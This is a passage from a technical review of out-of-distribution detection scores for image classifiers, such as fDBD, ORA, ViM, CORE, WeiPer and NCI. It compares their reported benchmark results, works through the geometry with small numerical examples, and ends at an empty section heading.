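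Both boundary scores did better than simpler alternatives on the same model. The energy score on the trained head had an average FPR95 of 30.06%, and MCM, which applies softmax to CLIP's text similarities, had 30.01%. However, the relative Mahalanobis score had a lower average FPR95, 22.57%, than ORA or fDBD with either kind of boundary. It compares a feature's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average with its distance to the training data as a whole. Like ORA with text boundaries, it needs no trained head, but it needs labelled training images to compute the class averages, while ORA with text boundaries needs only the class names and the overall mean. ORA with a trained head had a slightly higher AUROC than the relative Mahalanobis score, 95.03% against 94.49%.

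## Fourth view: feature-space distance leaves out too much

fDBD and ORA both start from the flat boundaries of the linear head, and there are two objections to this. One is that a boundary distance ignores the feature components that the head doesn't use, although these can reveal an unfamiliar image. Measuring from the training mean, as fDBD and ORA do, brings some of that information back, but only indirectly. The other objection is that the formula measures how far a feature is from a boundary, while what matters is the change needed to make the network answer differently.

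### ViM and the directions that training features rarely use

Training features vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Principal component analysis ranks perpendicular directions by how much the features vary along them, and the top-ranked ones span the principal subspace. ViM, a score from 2022, treats the part of a feature outside this subspace as its residual component, r. It subtracts the length of r from the energy score:

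ViM(z) = log Σ_c exp(logit_c) − α‖r‖

The constant α, set from the training images, puts the length on the same scale as the logits. An image with high logits can therefore still get a low score if its feature extends far in directions in which training features vary little.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) also describes ViM's residual as the part of the feature vector outside the principal subspace, but *CORE* describes it as the part that the classifier maps to zero. *CORE*'s description can't hold for every network. ViT-B/16 has 768-dimensional features and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its weight vectors will normally span the whole feature space and the classifier will map no part of the feature vector to zero, yet ViM still works on it.

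In Liu and Qin's 2024 tests, fDBD and ViM performed almost equally well on CIFAR-10, but fDBD's AUROC was more than three points higher on ImageNet.

### CORE and the direction of the residual

CORE splits the feature differently, using the weight vector of the predicted class f. The part along w_f and the residual are

z_∥ = [(z·w_f) / ‖w_f‖²] w_f and r = z − z_∥

For the feature (3, 2) in the three-class example, w₁ is (2, 0), so the part along w₁ is (3, 0) and the residual is (0, 2). *CORE* calls the residual the part that the classifier discards. The residual doesn't affect the predicted class's logit, but it can affect the others. Here it supplies all of class 2's logit, so removing it would lower that logit from 4 to 0 and triple the distance to the nearest boundary, from 0.707 to 2.121. The residual therefore combines components that affect no logit with components that boundary distances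 already reflect.

ViM uses the length of the residual, while CORE uses its direction. For each class, CORE averages the residuals of some training images and scales the result to length 1, which gives a typical direction m_c. A new image gets the score

CORE(z) = standardised energy + standardised cos(r, m_f)

where standardising means subtracting the average over ID training images and dividing by the standard deviation.

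The direction of the residual can add information. Suppose the example has a third coordinate, in which all three weight vectors are zero, and the training features of class 1 lie close to (3, 0, 2). An unfamiliar image with the feature (3, 0, −2) has the same logits and boundary distances as an image with the feature (3, 0, 2). Its residual also has the same length but points the opposite way, so the cosine is −1 instead of 1.

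The tests covered five networks, with eight OOD sets for each, and 16 rival scores. Average AUROC in percent for some of them was:

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 80.3 | 77.2 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| Residual direction alone | 75.3 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 88.2 |
| CORE | 82.1 | 80.8 | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.7 |
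| ViM | 80.3 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 77.4 | 89.6 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 81.1 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 89.3 |
| Mahalanobis + nearest neighbours | 87.7 | 85.1 | 76.7 | 71.2 | 81.7 |

The residual direction beat energy on the three ImageNet networks and lost to it on the two CIFAR-100 networks, but the sum beat both on all five. The gain was uneven across OOD sets. On ResNet-50, about three quarters of the gain came from two of the eight sets, Texture and ImageNet-O. On SSB-hard, one of the standard near-OOD sets, CORE did worse than energy on ResNet-50 (67.6% against 70.3%) and ViT-B/16 (70.1% against 71.5%), and better on Swin-B (83.1% against 79.1%).

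*CORE* attributes the gain to the two signals coming from perpendicular subspaces and so tending to fail on different images. This isn't quite right, because the energy score uses every class's logit and therefore part of the residual, and because perpendicular components can still be statistically related. But the measured correlation was weak on most networks, between 0.06 and 0.49 for ID images, so the two signals complement each other in practice.

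Once the network has computed the feature, CORE takes less than 0.001 milliseconds to score an image, compared with 0.34 milliseconds for nearest neighbours. On ImageNet it needs only about 13 training images per class, and using the full training set raised AUROC by at most 0.8 points.

Neither fDBD nor ORA was among the 16 rival methods, but fDBD can be roughly compared with CORE by their gains over softmax. In Liu and Qin's NCI experiments with an ImageNet ResNet-50, fDBD averaged 4.5 points more than softmax over five OOD sets. On the same five sets, CORE averages 86.4%, 6.1 points more than softmax. The 1.6-point difference between these gains is small, and it comes from separate experiments on one type of network.

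### P-OCS and random perturbations

Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define the residual much as ViM does, after subtracting the training mean. Their detector, P-OCS, leaves the part of the feature in the principal subspace alone and multiplies the residual by a random matrix:

A = [(1 − ε)I + εQ]D

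Here I is the identity matrix, D stretches or shrinks each coordinate by a random factor, and Q is a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths. The parameter ε sets how much of Q to mix in. The detector can repeat the step with a new matrix each time. The score is the total distance the feature moves, and a higher value means the image is more likely to be OOD.

Huang and colleagues found that one step was enough. With one step, the feature moves by (A − I)r, so doubling the residual doubles the score. The score is essentially the length of the residual with random weights on its coordinates. P-OCS doesn't run the head on the perturbed feature, so it doesn't measure whether the perturbation would change the network's answer.

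Huang and colleagues do not test the obvious comparison, the plain length of the residual. They do test a version with zero steps and report an AUROC of 99.77% and an FPR95 of 42.04% for it, but their formula would give every image in this version a score of zero. The two figures also contradict each other. An FPR95 of 42.04% means that the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 42.04% of OOD images. The 5% of ID images it rejects have higher scores than all of those OOD images, so they look more likely to be OOD. At least 2.1% of ID-OOD pairs are therefore in the wrong order, and the AUROC cannot be above 97.9%.

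One-step P-OCS separated photographs of skin diseases from OOD images with an AUROC of 100%. The ImageNet results appear only as bar charts, which show P-OCS outperforming the other methods on both a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt. The tests compared P-OCS only with softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, each combined with ReAct, and did not include ViM, fDBD or ORA.

One step of P-OCS takes on the order of P² operations, where P is the feature dimension. That is about four million operations for a 2,048-dimensional feature, while fDBD needs about three thousand for the same ImageNet network. These results are too limited to show that the extra computation makes P-OCS more accurate than fDBD.

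### WeiPer and the case for the class weights

Granz, Heurich and Landgraf (2024), in *WeiPer*, give a reason to stay close to the head. They argue that most directions in feature space look much the same for ID and OOD images, and that the informative ones lie near the class weight vectors. They create such directions by adding a random vector η to each weight vector:

w̃ = w_c + δ‖w_c‖ η/‖η‖

The number δ sets the length of the added part relative to the weight vector. WeiPer takes the dot product of the feature with each perturbed vector. It then makes one histogram of these products and another of the feature's own values, and compares each with the corresponding average histogram for the training images.

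When Granz and colleagues replaced the perturbed weights with purely random directions, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.53% to 69.62% on near-OOD images and from 93.15% to 75.83% on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100 it fell much less, from 76.68% to 70.68% on near-OOD images and from 68.95% to 67.23% on far-OOD images.

"Near the class weights" is also a loose description of the new directions. The histogram score worked best with δ = 2, where the new directions are about 63° from the original weights. A version that averages softmax scores over many perturbed heads worked best with δ = 4, or about 76°, where 90° would mean no relation. At δ = 4, the original weight vector contributes only 1/17 of the new vector's squared length. Most of what these directions measure therefore comes from elsewhere in the feature, yet they still improve detection. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the averaged softmax score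 raised AUROC from 76.02% to 77.68% on near-OOD images and from 85.23% to 89.33% on far-OOD images. This supports the view that the head's own directions leave out useful information.

The failure of random directions isn't evidence against CORE either, because CORE estimates its directions from training images. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any particular direction is typically about 0.04, so a signal that lies along one direction would hardly show up along a random one, even if the signal were strong.

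Granz and colleagues used the same OpenOOD networks and test sets as Liu and Qin did for NCI, so their results can be set beside fDBD's. WeiPer's full score adds the averaged softmax score to the histogram comparison. Average AUROC in percent, with every OOD set weighted equally, was:

| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.83 | 81.55 |
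| fDBD | 89.36 | 86.05 |
| ViM | 91.88 | 84.44 |
| WeiPer, full score | 92.26 | 89.34 |

WeiPer leads fDBD by about three points on both, but fDBD has no settings, while WeiPer has half a dozen, which Granz and colleagues tuned on validation sets. WeiPer also needs far more memory. With 100 perturbed copies of the head, it produces 1,000 values per image on CIFAR-10 and 100,000 on ImageNet.

WeiPer's lead over ViM disappears on ViT-B/16, where ViM does better on both near-OOD images (77.03% against 75.00%) and far-OOD images (92.84% against 90.32%). Granz and colleagues suggest that WeiPer does worse here because this network has fewer feature dimensions than classes.

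ViM's performance varies between networks of this design. On the two standard near-OOD sets, it beat softmax 77.03% to 73.52% with the ViT-B/16 that Granz and colleagues used, but lost 68.5% to 74.3% with the differently trained ViT-B/16 in *CORE*. The value of the residual therefore depends on a network's training as well as its architecture.

### Searching for a counterfactual

The objection about the network's answer concerns how the distance is defined. A counterfactual for an image is the smallest change to it that makes the network give a different answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* keeps the structure of fDBD but replaces each boundary distance with the distance to a counterfactual. In the image-space version, the score is

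s(x) = [1/(C − 1)] Σ_{c≠f} ‖x′_c − x‖ / ‖x − μ_x‖

where x is the image as a vector of pixel values, x′_c is a nearby image that the network assigns to class c, and μ_x is the average training image. This version measures what the objection says a detector should measure. However, the paper reports results only for the embedding-space version, which replaces the images with their penultimate features. It states that this version is faster and separates ID from OOD images better.

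A better search would gain little in embedding space, because the boundaries there are flat and the Carlini–Wagner search agreed with the formula to within 1.5%. The searches in the paper are much coarser than the formula. NNCE takes the nearest training feature that the network assigns to class c. NICE starts from that neighbour and copies some of its values into the original feature, looking for a smaller change that still alters the class.

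For the feature (3, 2), suppose the nearest training feature of class 2 is (2, 4). NNCE gives a distance of 2.24, although the boundary is only 0.707 away. Its score is a nearest-neighbour distance to the other classes, so it also depends on feature components that don't affect the head's output. Any gain over fDBD could come from this dependence rather than from a more accurate distance to the boundary.

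The tests used the ResNet-18s from OpenOOD and four OOD sets for each training set. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives averages in percent, with NICE as the search on CIFAR-10 and NNCE on the other two:

| Training classes | fDBD AUROC | Counterfactual AUROC | fDBD FPR95 | Counterfactual FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.16 | 93.50 | 23.81 | 25.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.95 | 97.05 | 51.42 | 13.79 |
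| ImageNet-200 | 90.21 | 92.55 | 35.01 | 33.55 |

A more precise distance doesn't explain the 15-point gain on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the average score of ID images was 0.14 with NICE and 0.32 with NNCE, so NICE found much closer counterfactuals. Yet NNCE, the coarser search, did better on CIFAR-100. The paper suggests that having more boundaries makes the score more accurate, but its own test gives little support to this, since using only the 25 most probable rival classes still gave an AUROC of 96.85%. The gain has no explanation yet and needs independent confirmation.

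On ImageNet-200, most of the gain comes from one OOD set, OpenImage-O, where AUROC rose from 91.73% to 99.63%. On the other three sets, AUROC rose by about half a point on average, and fDBD had the lower FPR95 on all three.

On SVHN, fDBD has an AUROC of 92.93% here, but only 87.45% in Liu and Qin's NCI experiments. Softmax's AUROC is almost the same in both, 91.56% and 91.46%, so the difference probably comes from how each group implemented fDBD and not from the networks. With the implementation used here, fDBD would probably also have come closer to ViM and WeiPer on CIFAR-10.

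The search is slower than the formula. NNCE took 8.74 milliseconds to score a CIFAR-100 image for all the rival classes and 2.24 for 25 of them, running on an ordinary processor. Liu and Qin's time for fDBD was 0.53 milliseconds, but they used a graphics processor and CIFAR-10, which has a tenth as many classes. The search also has to store the training features. The extra time and storage bring almost no improvement on CIFAR-10, but they would be well worth it on CIFAR-100 if the result holds up.

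In return, the user gets an explanation for each decision. In one demonstration, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3. The nearest training images showed that the 8's feature was closer to a 2 than to any 3, which suggests that the image fits neither class.

### The boundary probe in TriScore

Gursoy and Mansard estimate the cost of crossing a boundary without a search. Their detector combines three signals: an energy score, a measure of how much the softmax probabilities change when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped, and the boundary probe. The probe works as follows:

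1. Subtract the average of the next four logits from the highest logit to get a margin, Δ.
2. Compute the gradient g of this margin with respect to a feature vector late in the network.
3. Divide |Δ| by ‖g‖. The result is the distance at which the margin would reach zero if it kept falling at its current rate.
4. Take the negative logarithm of the squared distance, so that a higher value means a more fragile prediction.
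5. Repeat for the mirrored and cropped images and average the three values.

If the margin used only the second-highest logit, and the gradient were taken at the penultimate feature, step 3 would give the ordinary distance to the boundary with that class. Averaging four competing logits makes the margin more stable, but the result is the distance to a different surface. With logits of 10, 9, 5, 5 and 5, the top two differ by 1, but Δ is 4.

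Gursoy and Mansard take the gradient just before the head, whereas a gradient taken at an early layer would bring in the curved boundaries of the deeper network. In ResNet-50, only an average over image positions and the linear head follow that point, and both are linear. The gradient's length is therefore a fixed fraction of the length of the difference between w_f and the average of the four rivals' weight vectors. For this network, the probe is a closed formula much like the one for boundary distance, and stored weights could replace the gradient computation. The probe still measures movement in feature space, not the change needed in the image.

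The ablations cover ordinary OOD sets and adversarial images, which are ImageNet photographs with small changes designed to make the classifier fail. Average AUROC over four ImageNet networks, in percent, was:

| Signals | OOD sets | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Margin alone | 83.96 | 58.86 |
| Boundary probe alone | 84.50 | 59.47 |
| Energy | 80.8 | 61.0 |
| Energy + probe | 81.9 | 64.0 |
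| Energy + consistency | 81.5 | 61.3 |
| Energy + consistency + probe | 82.9 | 61.9 |
| TriScore | 82.7 | 65.8 |

Dividing the margin by its gradient adds only about half a point. Adding the probe to the other signals gains 1.1 to 1.4 points on OOD sets and 0.6 to 3.0 on adversarial images. TriScore uses the same three signals as the row above it, but gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for the image. The first two rows come from a separate comparison and are inconsistent with the rest. In the comparison used for the other rows, the probe alone scores 76.8% and 63.2%. The probe alone is better than the whole detector at finding OOD images in one comparison but about six points worse in the other.

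On unaltered ID images, the probe was closely related to softmax confidence, and it predicted misclassification. Gursoy and Mansard conclude that the probe mainly identifies difficult images in that setting and adds separate information only under attack.

TriScore needs three forward and three backward passes through parts of the network for each image, while fDBD needs only the forward pass that classifies it. The extra computation isn't justified for ordinary OOD detection, because ViM, nearest neighbours and NCI all had a higher average AUROC than TriScore on the OOD sets. The comparison covered 15 other methods, but not fDBD or ORA. On adversarial images, TriScore had the highest average AUROC on all four networks, but it reached only 62% to 72%, and an attacker who targets the detector itself can evade it.

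## Does boundary distance say more than the logits?

Each boundary distance is a logit gap divided by a length that is the same for every image, so an image's logits are enough to compute all its boundary distances. Liu and Qin attribute fDBD's lead over softmax and energy to information in feature space, which they believe comes from both the distances and the division by the deviation. This can't be true of the distances, which contain no information about an image beyond its logits.

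A score can still do better by using the same information differently, and fDBD also uses one number that the logits don't determine, the deviation ‖z − μ‖. ORA has the same inputs. The dispute is therefore about whether dividing each logit gap by a fixed length helps, and whether including the deviation helps.

### A head where the average distance is the maximum logit

Suppose the head has no biases, the training mean is at the origin, and the C weight vectors each have length ρ and form the symmetric frame of neural collapse.

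1. The weight vectors sum to zero, so the logits do too. The rivals' logits therefore add up to −w_f·z.
2. The C − 1 logit gaps add up to (C − 1)w_f·z + w_f·z = C w_f·z, so the average gap is C/(C − 1) times w_f·z.
3. Every weight difference has length ρ√(2C/(C − 1)). Dividing the average gap by this length gives

average boundary distance = √(C / (2(C − 1))) · w_f·z / ρ

Here w_f·z is the maximum logit and everything else is constant, so the two scores rank images identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95.

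With three classes and ρ = 2, the weight vectors could be (2, 0), (−1, √3) and (−1, −√3). The features (3, 0) and (3, 1) then both have a maximum logit of 6. The first is 2.598 from both of the predicted class's boundaries. The second is 2.098 from one and 3.098 from the other, so its average distance is also 2.598.

Dividing by the deviation, which is ‖z‖ here, turns the average distance into a constant times the cosine between w_f and z. The two features now have fDBD scores of 0.866 and 0.822. Doubling the feature (3, 0) to (6, 0) doubles its maximum logit to 12 but leaves its fDBD score at 0.866. fDBD depends only on the feature's direction, while the maximum logit also depends on its length. The two scores can therefore rank images differently even in this ideal case, but only because fDBD divides by the deviation.

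### Where real heads differ

For any head, the average logit gap is C/(C − 1) times the difference between the maximum logit and the mean logit. The mean logit is zero in the symmetric case but varies between images if the weight vectors don't sum to zero. Subtracting the mean then removes the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect softmax either. This departure from symmetry could hurt detection as easily as help it.

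Unequal weight differences also matter because they make some rivals' logit gaps count for more in the average. fDBD's correction for a training mean that doesn't lie on every boundary matters too.

### Testing the two changes on ImageNet

Liu and Qin scored images with the average boundary distance, with the deviation alone and with their ratio, fDBD. The network was the ordinarily trained ResNet-50. The table adds their figures for energy and gives AUROC in percent:

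| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Texture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 89.95 | 85.89 | 82.86 | 85.99 | 86.17 |
| Average boundary distance | 90.51 | 85.55 | 83.05 | 86.79 | 86.48 |
| Deviation | 47.84 | 58.59 | 58.95 | 41.92 | 51.83 |
| fDBD | 93.67 | 86.97 | 84.27 | 92.12 | 89.26 |

Without the division, boundary distance performs about as well as energy. Its average AUROC is 0.3 points higher, but its average FPR95 is worse, at 59.9% against 58.4%. The energy figures come from the 2022 paper that introduced the nearest-neighbour score, so differences this small are little evidence that either score is better.

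The average distance compares slightly more favourably with the maximum logit. Demirel and colleagues report an FPR95 of 64.29% for the maximum logit on a ResNet-50 with the same four OOD sets, about four points worse than the average distance. The two scores would perform equally well if the head were symmetric, so its asymmetry seems to help here. But energy, which also needs only the logits, does at least as well as the average distance.

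Nearly all of fDBD's advantage over energy therefore comes from dividing by the deviation. This raises AUROC on every set, by 5.3 points on Texture, 3.2 on iNaturalist, 1.4 on SUN and 1.2 on Places. Yet the deviation is almost useless by itself, with an FPR95 between 97% and 100% on all four sets, compared with 95% for a random score.

### What the deviation adds

A likely explanation, which Liu and Qin don't test, is that the deviation includes components of the feature that the head doesn't use. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, at least 1,049 of the 2,048 feature dimensions don't affect the boundary distances but can still contribute to ‖z − μ‖.

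In the three-class example with an unused third dimension and the training mean at the origin, the features (3, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 4) have the same average boundary distance, 2.093. But the first is 3.606 from the training mean and the second is 5.385, so their fDBD scores are 0.580 and 0.389. If the training mean were (0, 0, 4) instead, the scores would swap, because a large component that doesn't affect the logits lowers the score only if it is unusual for the training data.

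This raises the question of why the deviation doesn't detect OOD images by itself. One possible answer is that features also vary in overall size. Take two ID and two OOD features, and suppose that the average boundary distance is proportional to the length of the part the head uses:

| Feature | Used part | Ignored part | Deviation | Used part / deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.8 |
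| ID | 8 | 6 | 10 | 0.8 |
| OOD | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.6 |
| OOD | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0.6 |

The used part has an AUROC of 75% because the larger OOD feature scores above the smaller ID feature. The deviation has an AUROC of 50% because both groups contain the same values, but the ratio separates the groups perfectly.

The results on Texture fit this explanation. ViM and nearest neighbours, which both use components the head ignores, are by far the best methods on Texture in Liu and Qin's ImageNet comparison, with AUROCs of about 97%. Texture is also where dividing by the deviation helps most. The same pattern appears in Liu and Qin's later tests of two DenseNets. fDBD's average AUROC was 94.27% on CIFAR-10, against 92.00% for energy, and 82.63% on CIFAR-100, against 76.92%. Texture, one of six OOD sets in each test, accounts for about three quarters of the gain on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100.

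But the deviation also contains components that the head uses and that don't favour the predicted class. This is why (3, 1) scores below (3, 0) in the symmetric example, which has no ignored dimension. Dividing by only the used part of the deviation and comparing the result with fDBD would show how much each kind of component matters.

The explanation also needs adjusting for networks like ViT-B/16, whose head can give some feature dimensions little weight but normally gives none exactly zero. fDBD still averaged 92.89% with ViT-B/16 on the four ImageNet sets, compared with 92.77% for ViM. Without a figure for the undivided distance, though, we can't tell what the division contributed.

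### NCI: alignment plus a norm

NCI, which appeared at CVPR in 2025, starts from the cosine that remains in the symmetric case:

NCI(z) = ‖w_f‖ cos(w_f, z − μ) + α‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature's entries, and α sets its influence. The first term, the alignment term, can be written as w_f·(z − μ)/‖z − μ‖. The numerator is the amount by which the predicted class's logit exceeds its value at the training mean. Like fDBD, the alignment term therefore depends only on logits and the deviation, but it doesn't use the other classes' logits.

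Liu and Qin derive the alignment term from neural collapse, during which each centred training feature z − μ approaches a positive multiple of its class's weight vector. They expect the features of new ID images to follow this trend, but not those of OOD images. Measuring the distance to that multiple would require estimating its size, which is unreliable before collapse is complete, so they compare directions instead, using the cosine. They multiply the cosine by ‖w_f‖ to accept a wider range of directions for classes with longer weight vectors, because those classes tend to have larger decision regions.

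These choices also gave the best results on the ImageNet ResNet-50. Over five OOD sets, AUROC averaged 84.4% for the alignment term, 83.3% for the plain cosine and 75.2% for the Euclidean distance.

The norm term has a separate justification. A symmetric frame needs room, so training should push the features of known classes away from the origin, while nothing pushes unfamiliar features outwards. To set α, Liu and Qin tried four powers of ten on images of random noise and chose 0.01 for CIFAR-10 and 0.001 for ImageNet. The average AUROC in percent on the OpenOOD test sets was:

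| Score | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.00 | 84.04 |
| NCI, alignment term only | 90.47 | 84.41 |
| NCI | 90.46 | 88.78 |
| fDBD | 89.36 | 86.05 |
| Energy with Scale | 86.01 | 90.28 |

(Liu and Qin print 88.56% for NCI on ImageNet, but their five individual results average 88.78%.)

fDBD is 1.6 points better than the alignment term on ImageNet and 1.1 points worse on CIFAR-10, so using all the rival classes and their boundaries isn't consistently better. The alignment term is less than half a point better than energy on both datasets. Adding the norm term improves the result by more than four points on ImageNet but not at all on CIFAR-10. On a Swin v2 transformer, the norm term raised the average from 78.9% to about 81%, compared with 76.7% for energy with Scale.

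The geometric argument for the norm term doesn't fully explain these gains. The frame is defined by Euclidean lengths, but using the Euclidean norm instead of ‖z‖₁ would have raised the ImageNet average only to 85.8%. The feature vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have Euclidean length 4, but their ‖z‖₁ norms are 4 and 8. NCI's ‖z‖₁ term therefore favours features with many active values, which may be what distinguishes familiar images on this network.

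NCI and fDBD also treat the size of a feature in opposite ways, since a larger ‖z‖₁ raises NCI's score while a larger deviation from the training mean lowers fDBD's. With a ResNet-50, ‖z‖₁ alone had an AUROC of 90.9% on iNaturalist and 88.2% on Texture, while the deviation was no better than chance on either. The two measures can differ because a feature can deviate from the mean by being unusually small. If the training mean is (2, 2), the features (1, 1) and (3, 3) both have a deviation of 1.414, but their ‖z‖₁ values are 2 and 6.

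### Nine ImageNet networks

A broader comparison by Demirel and colleagues gives clearer evidence that fDBD can beat the logits. They tested nine ImageNet networks, including ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, and the transformers Swin, DeiT and EVA. "Pretrained" in the table means that the network first learned from the larger ImageNet-21K. The figures are average FPR95 in percent over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Texture:

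| Network | Maximum logit | Energy | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 60.69 | 78.70 | 36.44 | 39.03 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | 42.39 | 46.95 | 50.48 | 42.13 |
| Swin | 59.21 | 65.78 | 57.25 | 52.34 |
| Swin, pretrained | 40.86 | 42.33 | 39.63 | 38.92 |
| DeiT | 57.52 | 70.05 | 58.11 | 55.98 |
| DeiT, pretrained | 54.72 | 55.56 | 57.76 | 46.69 |
| EVA | 40.37 | 43.40 | 39.34 | 36.10 |
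| ResNet-50 | 64.29 | 58.41 | 63.03 | 51.19 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 97.59 | 98.46 | 96.02 | 32.78 |

fDBD does better than the maximum logit and energy on all nine, although its lead over the maximum logit ranges from 0.3 points to 65. On the contrastively trained ResNet-50, the maximum logit, energy and NCI all do worse than a random score, while fDBD has its best result. The softmax probability, computed from the same logits, has an FPR95 of 50.06% there.

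The logits of this network clearly contain useful information, so the problem must be how the maximum logit and energy use them. OOD images may have unusually high logits for every class, which would not affect softmax or fDBD. They may also have unusually long features, but fDBD largely removes this effect by dividing by the deviation. Without this division, the average distance still grows with feature length but does not depend on the overall level of the logits, so testing it on this network would help distinguish the two causes.

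NCI does worse than fDBD on eight of these nine networks, whereas it did better on both ResNets in Liu and Qin's own tests. The OOD sets differ, and the choice of α may differ too. Since α sets how much a feature's size adds to the NCI score, a poor choice could make detection much worse on a network where size is misleading.

fDBD's advantage is much smaller on near-OOD images. In Liu and Qin's ResNet-50 results, fDBD averages 76.6% AUROC across SSB-hard and NINCO, and energy averages 75.9%. fDBD does better than energy on NINCO but worse on SSB-hard.

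### The choice of centre

If most of the benefit comes from the deviation, the choice of reference point should matter. Measured from a very distant point, the deviation would be nearly the same for every image, so dividing by it would hardly change the ranking.

Demirel and colleagues tested other centres for ORA on contrastively trained networks. They used the means of single classes, and points made by taking the maximum, minimum or median of each feature dimension separately. The average FPR95 in percent was:

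| Centre | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 10.97 | 25.04 |
| One fixed class's mean | 11.73–13.27 | 24.75–31.48 |
| Predicted class's mean | 12.42 | 43.02 |
| Elementwise median | 11.02 | 34.04 |
| Elementwise maximum | 13.18 | 32.07 |
| Elementwise minimum | 13.85 | 44.43 |

In Demirel and colleagues' ImageNet results, using the mean of class 1000 as the centre gave a slightly lower FPR95 than using the training mean (24.75% against 25.04%) and the same AUROC (94.26%). This is an exception to their conclusion that the training mean is consistently the best centre. They tried only five of the thousand class means, so others may do better. The mean of class 1000 did better than the training mean on iNaturalist, SUN and Places but worse on Texture (19.31% against 15.39%), where all five class means did worse.

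The predicted class's mean is a poor centre for ORA on ImageNet. Demirel and colleagues suggest that it biases the angles towards that class, which makes them harder to compare between classes. Familiar features also tend to lie near their own class mean, and ORA is very sensitive to direction close to its centre. In a fully collapsed network, a feature would lie exactly on its class mean and the angle would be undefined.

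These experiments support the training mean as a sensible default for ORA, but they don't show that it is special. They also don't test whether fDBD is as sensitive as ORA to the choice of centre.

### A centre computed from the head

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, presented at ICML in 2026, applies fDBD and NCI to language models, where computing a training mean is impractical because the training data are huge and often private. The paper replaces μ with the point where the logits of all possible next tokens vary least, which depends only on the head's weights and biases. If the head has no biases, this point is the origin, because all the logits are zero there. On commonsense questions answered by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, NCI without its norm term detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 66.07% using this point, and 62.79% using a mean estimated from the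 benchmark's training questions. Perplexity, a standard score based on the probabilities of the generated tokens, reached 63.23%, and fDBD with the same substitute for the mean reached 68.15%. fDBD also beat perplexity on two sets of mathematics problems, by 6.0 and 3.0 points. The paper reports that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as in the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

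## Nearest, average or furthest boundary?

The distance to the nearest boundary has the clearest meaning, because it is how far a feature must move before the prediction changes. That makes it a natural choice for predicting errors on known classes. For OOD detection, however, it does worse than an average over all the rival classes, and the largest angle did best in the one experiment that also tried it. This is puzzling because the furthest boundary has the least clear meaning, since moving a feature to it may not change the prediction to the rival class.

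Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe fDBD as the distance to the nearest boundary, although the formula they print averages over all the boundaries.

### Two ablations

In an ablation, Liu and Qin scored each image by averaging its k smallest boundary distances and dividing by the deviation. With k = 1, the score uses only the nearest boundary. With k = 9 on CIFAR-10 or k = 999 on ImageNet, it uses every boundary and is the same as fDBD. On ResNets trained with ordinary cross-entropy, detection improved on both benchmarks as k grew, which Liu and Qin take as support for using every distance.

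They never tested the largest distance alone, and little can be learned about it from their curve. Averaging 999 distances instead of 998 adds the furthest boundary with a weight of only 1/999, so the average would barely change even if that distance were very informative. Some of the improvement may also come from averaging out noise in the individual distances.

Demirel and colleagues did test both extremes, using angles on networks with supervised contrastive training. The table adds fDBD on the same networks, with all figures in percent:

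| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | 32.02 | 95.23 | 79.15 | 81.38 |
| Average angle | 11.84 | 97.59 | 32.76 | 92.87 |
| Largest angle (ORA) | 10.97 | 97.67 | 25.04 | 94.26 |
| fDBD | 11.85 | 97.60 | 32.78 | 92.86 |

The smallest angle does badly on ImageNet even compared with older scores such as softmax, which has an FPR95 of 50.06% on the same network. The largest angle is clearly better than the average on ImageNet, but its lead on CIFAR-10 is only 0.08 points of AUROC, which hardly supports Demirel and colleagues' claim of a clear improvement on both benchmarks.

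### The source of ORA's lead

The average angle matches fDBD on both networks, so ORA's advantage there seems to come from taking the largest angle rather than from leaving out sin α. This inference is based on Demirel and colleagues' tables. They don't draw it themselves, and averages over four OOD sets could hide differences that cancel out.

The match makes sense if sin α is usually close to 1. fDBD then averages sin θ, which is almost proportional to θ for small angles, so the two averages rank images in nearly the same order.

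It is less clear how much using the largest angle helps on other networks. ORA had a lower average FPR95 than fDBD on all nine ImageNet networks that Demirel and colleagues compared, by 0.8 points on Swin to 12.6 on the pretrained ConvNeXt. But they report results for the average angle only on the contrastive ResNet-50, so something other than the largest angle could explain ORA's lead on the other eight. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, ORA led by only 0.2 points.

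Demirel and colleagues' figures for the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 are also inconsistent. ORA's average FPR95 is 43.63% in the main comparison, 44.58% in the experiment on combining networks and 49.32% in an appendix. fDBD's is 51.19% or 51.35%, so ORA's lead could be less than two points or more than seven. The results behind the 51.19% average match Liu and Qin's published results on every OOD set, which suggests that Demirel and colleagues copied them. If so, it is safer to compare the 44.58% and 51.35% from the experiment on combining networks.

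### Why the nearest boundary might do badly

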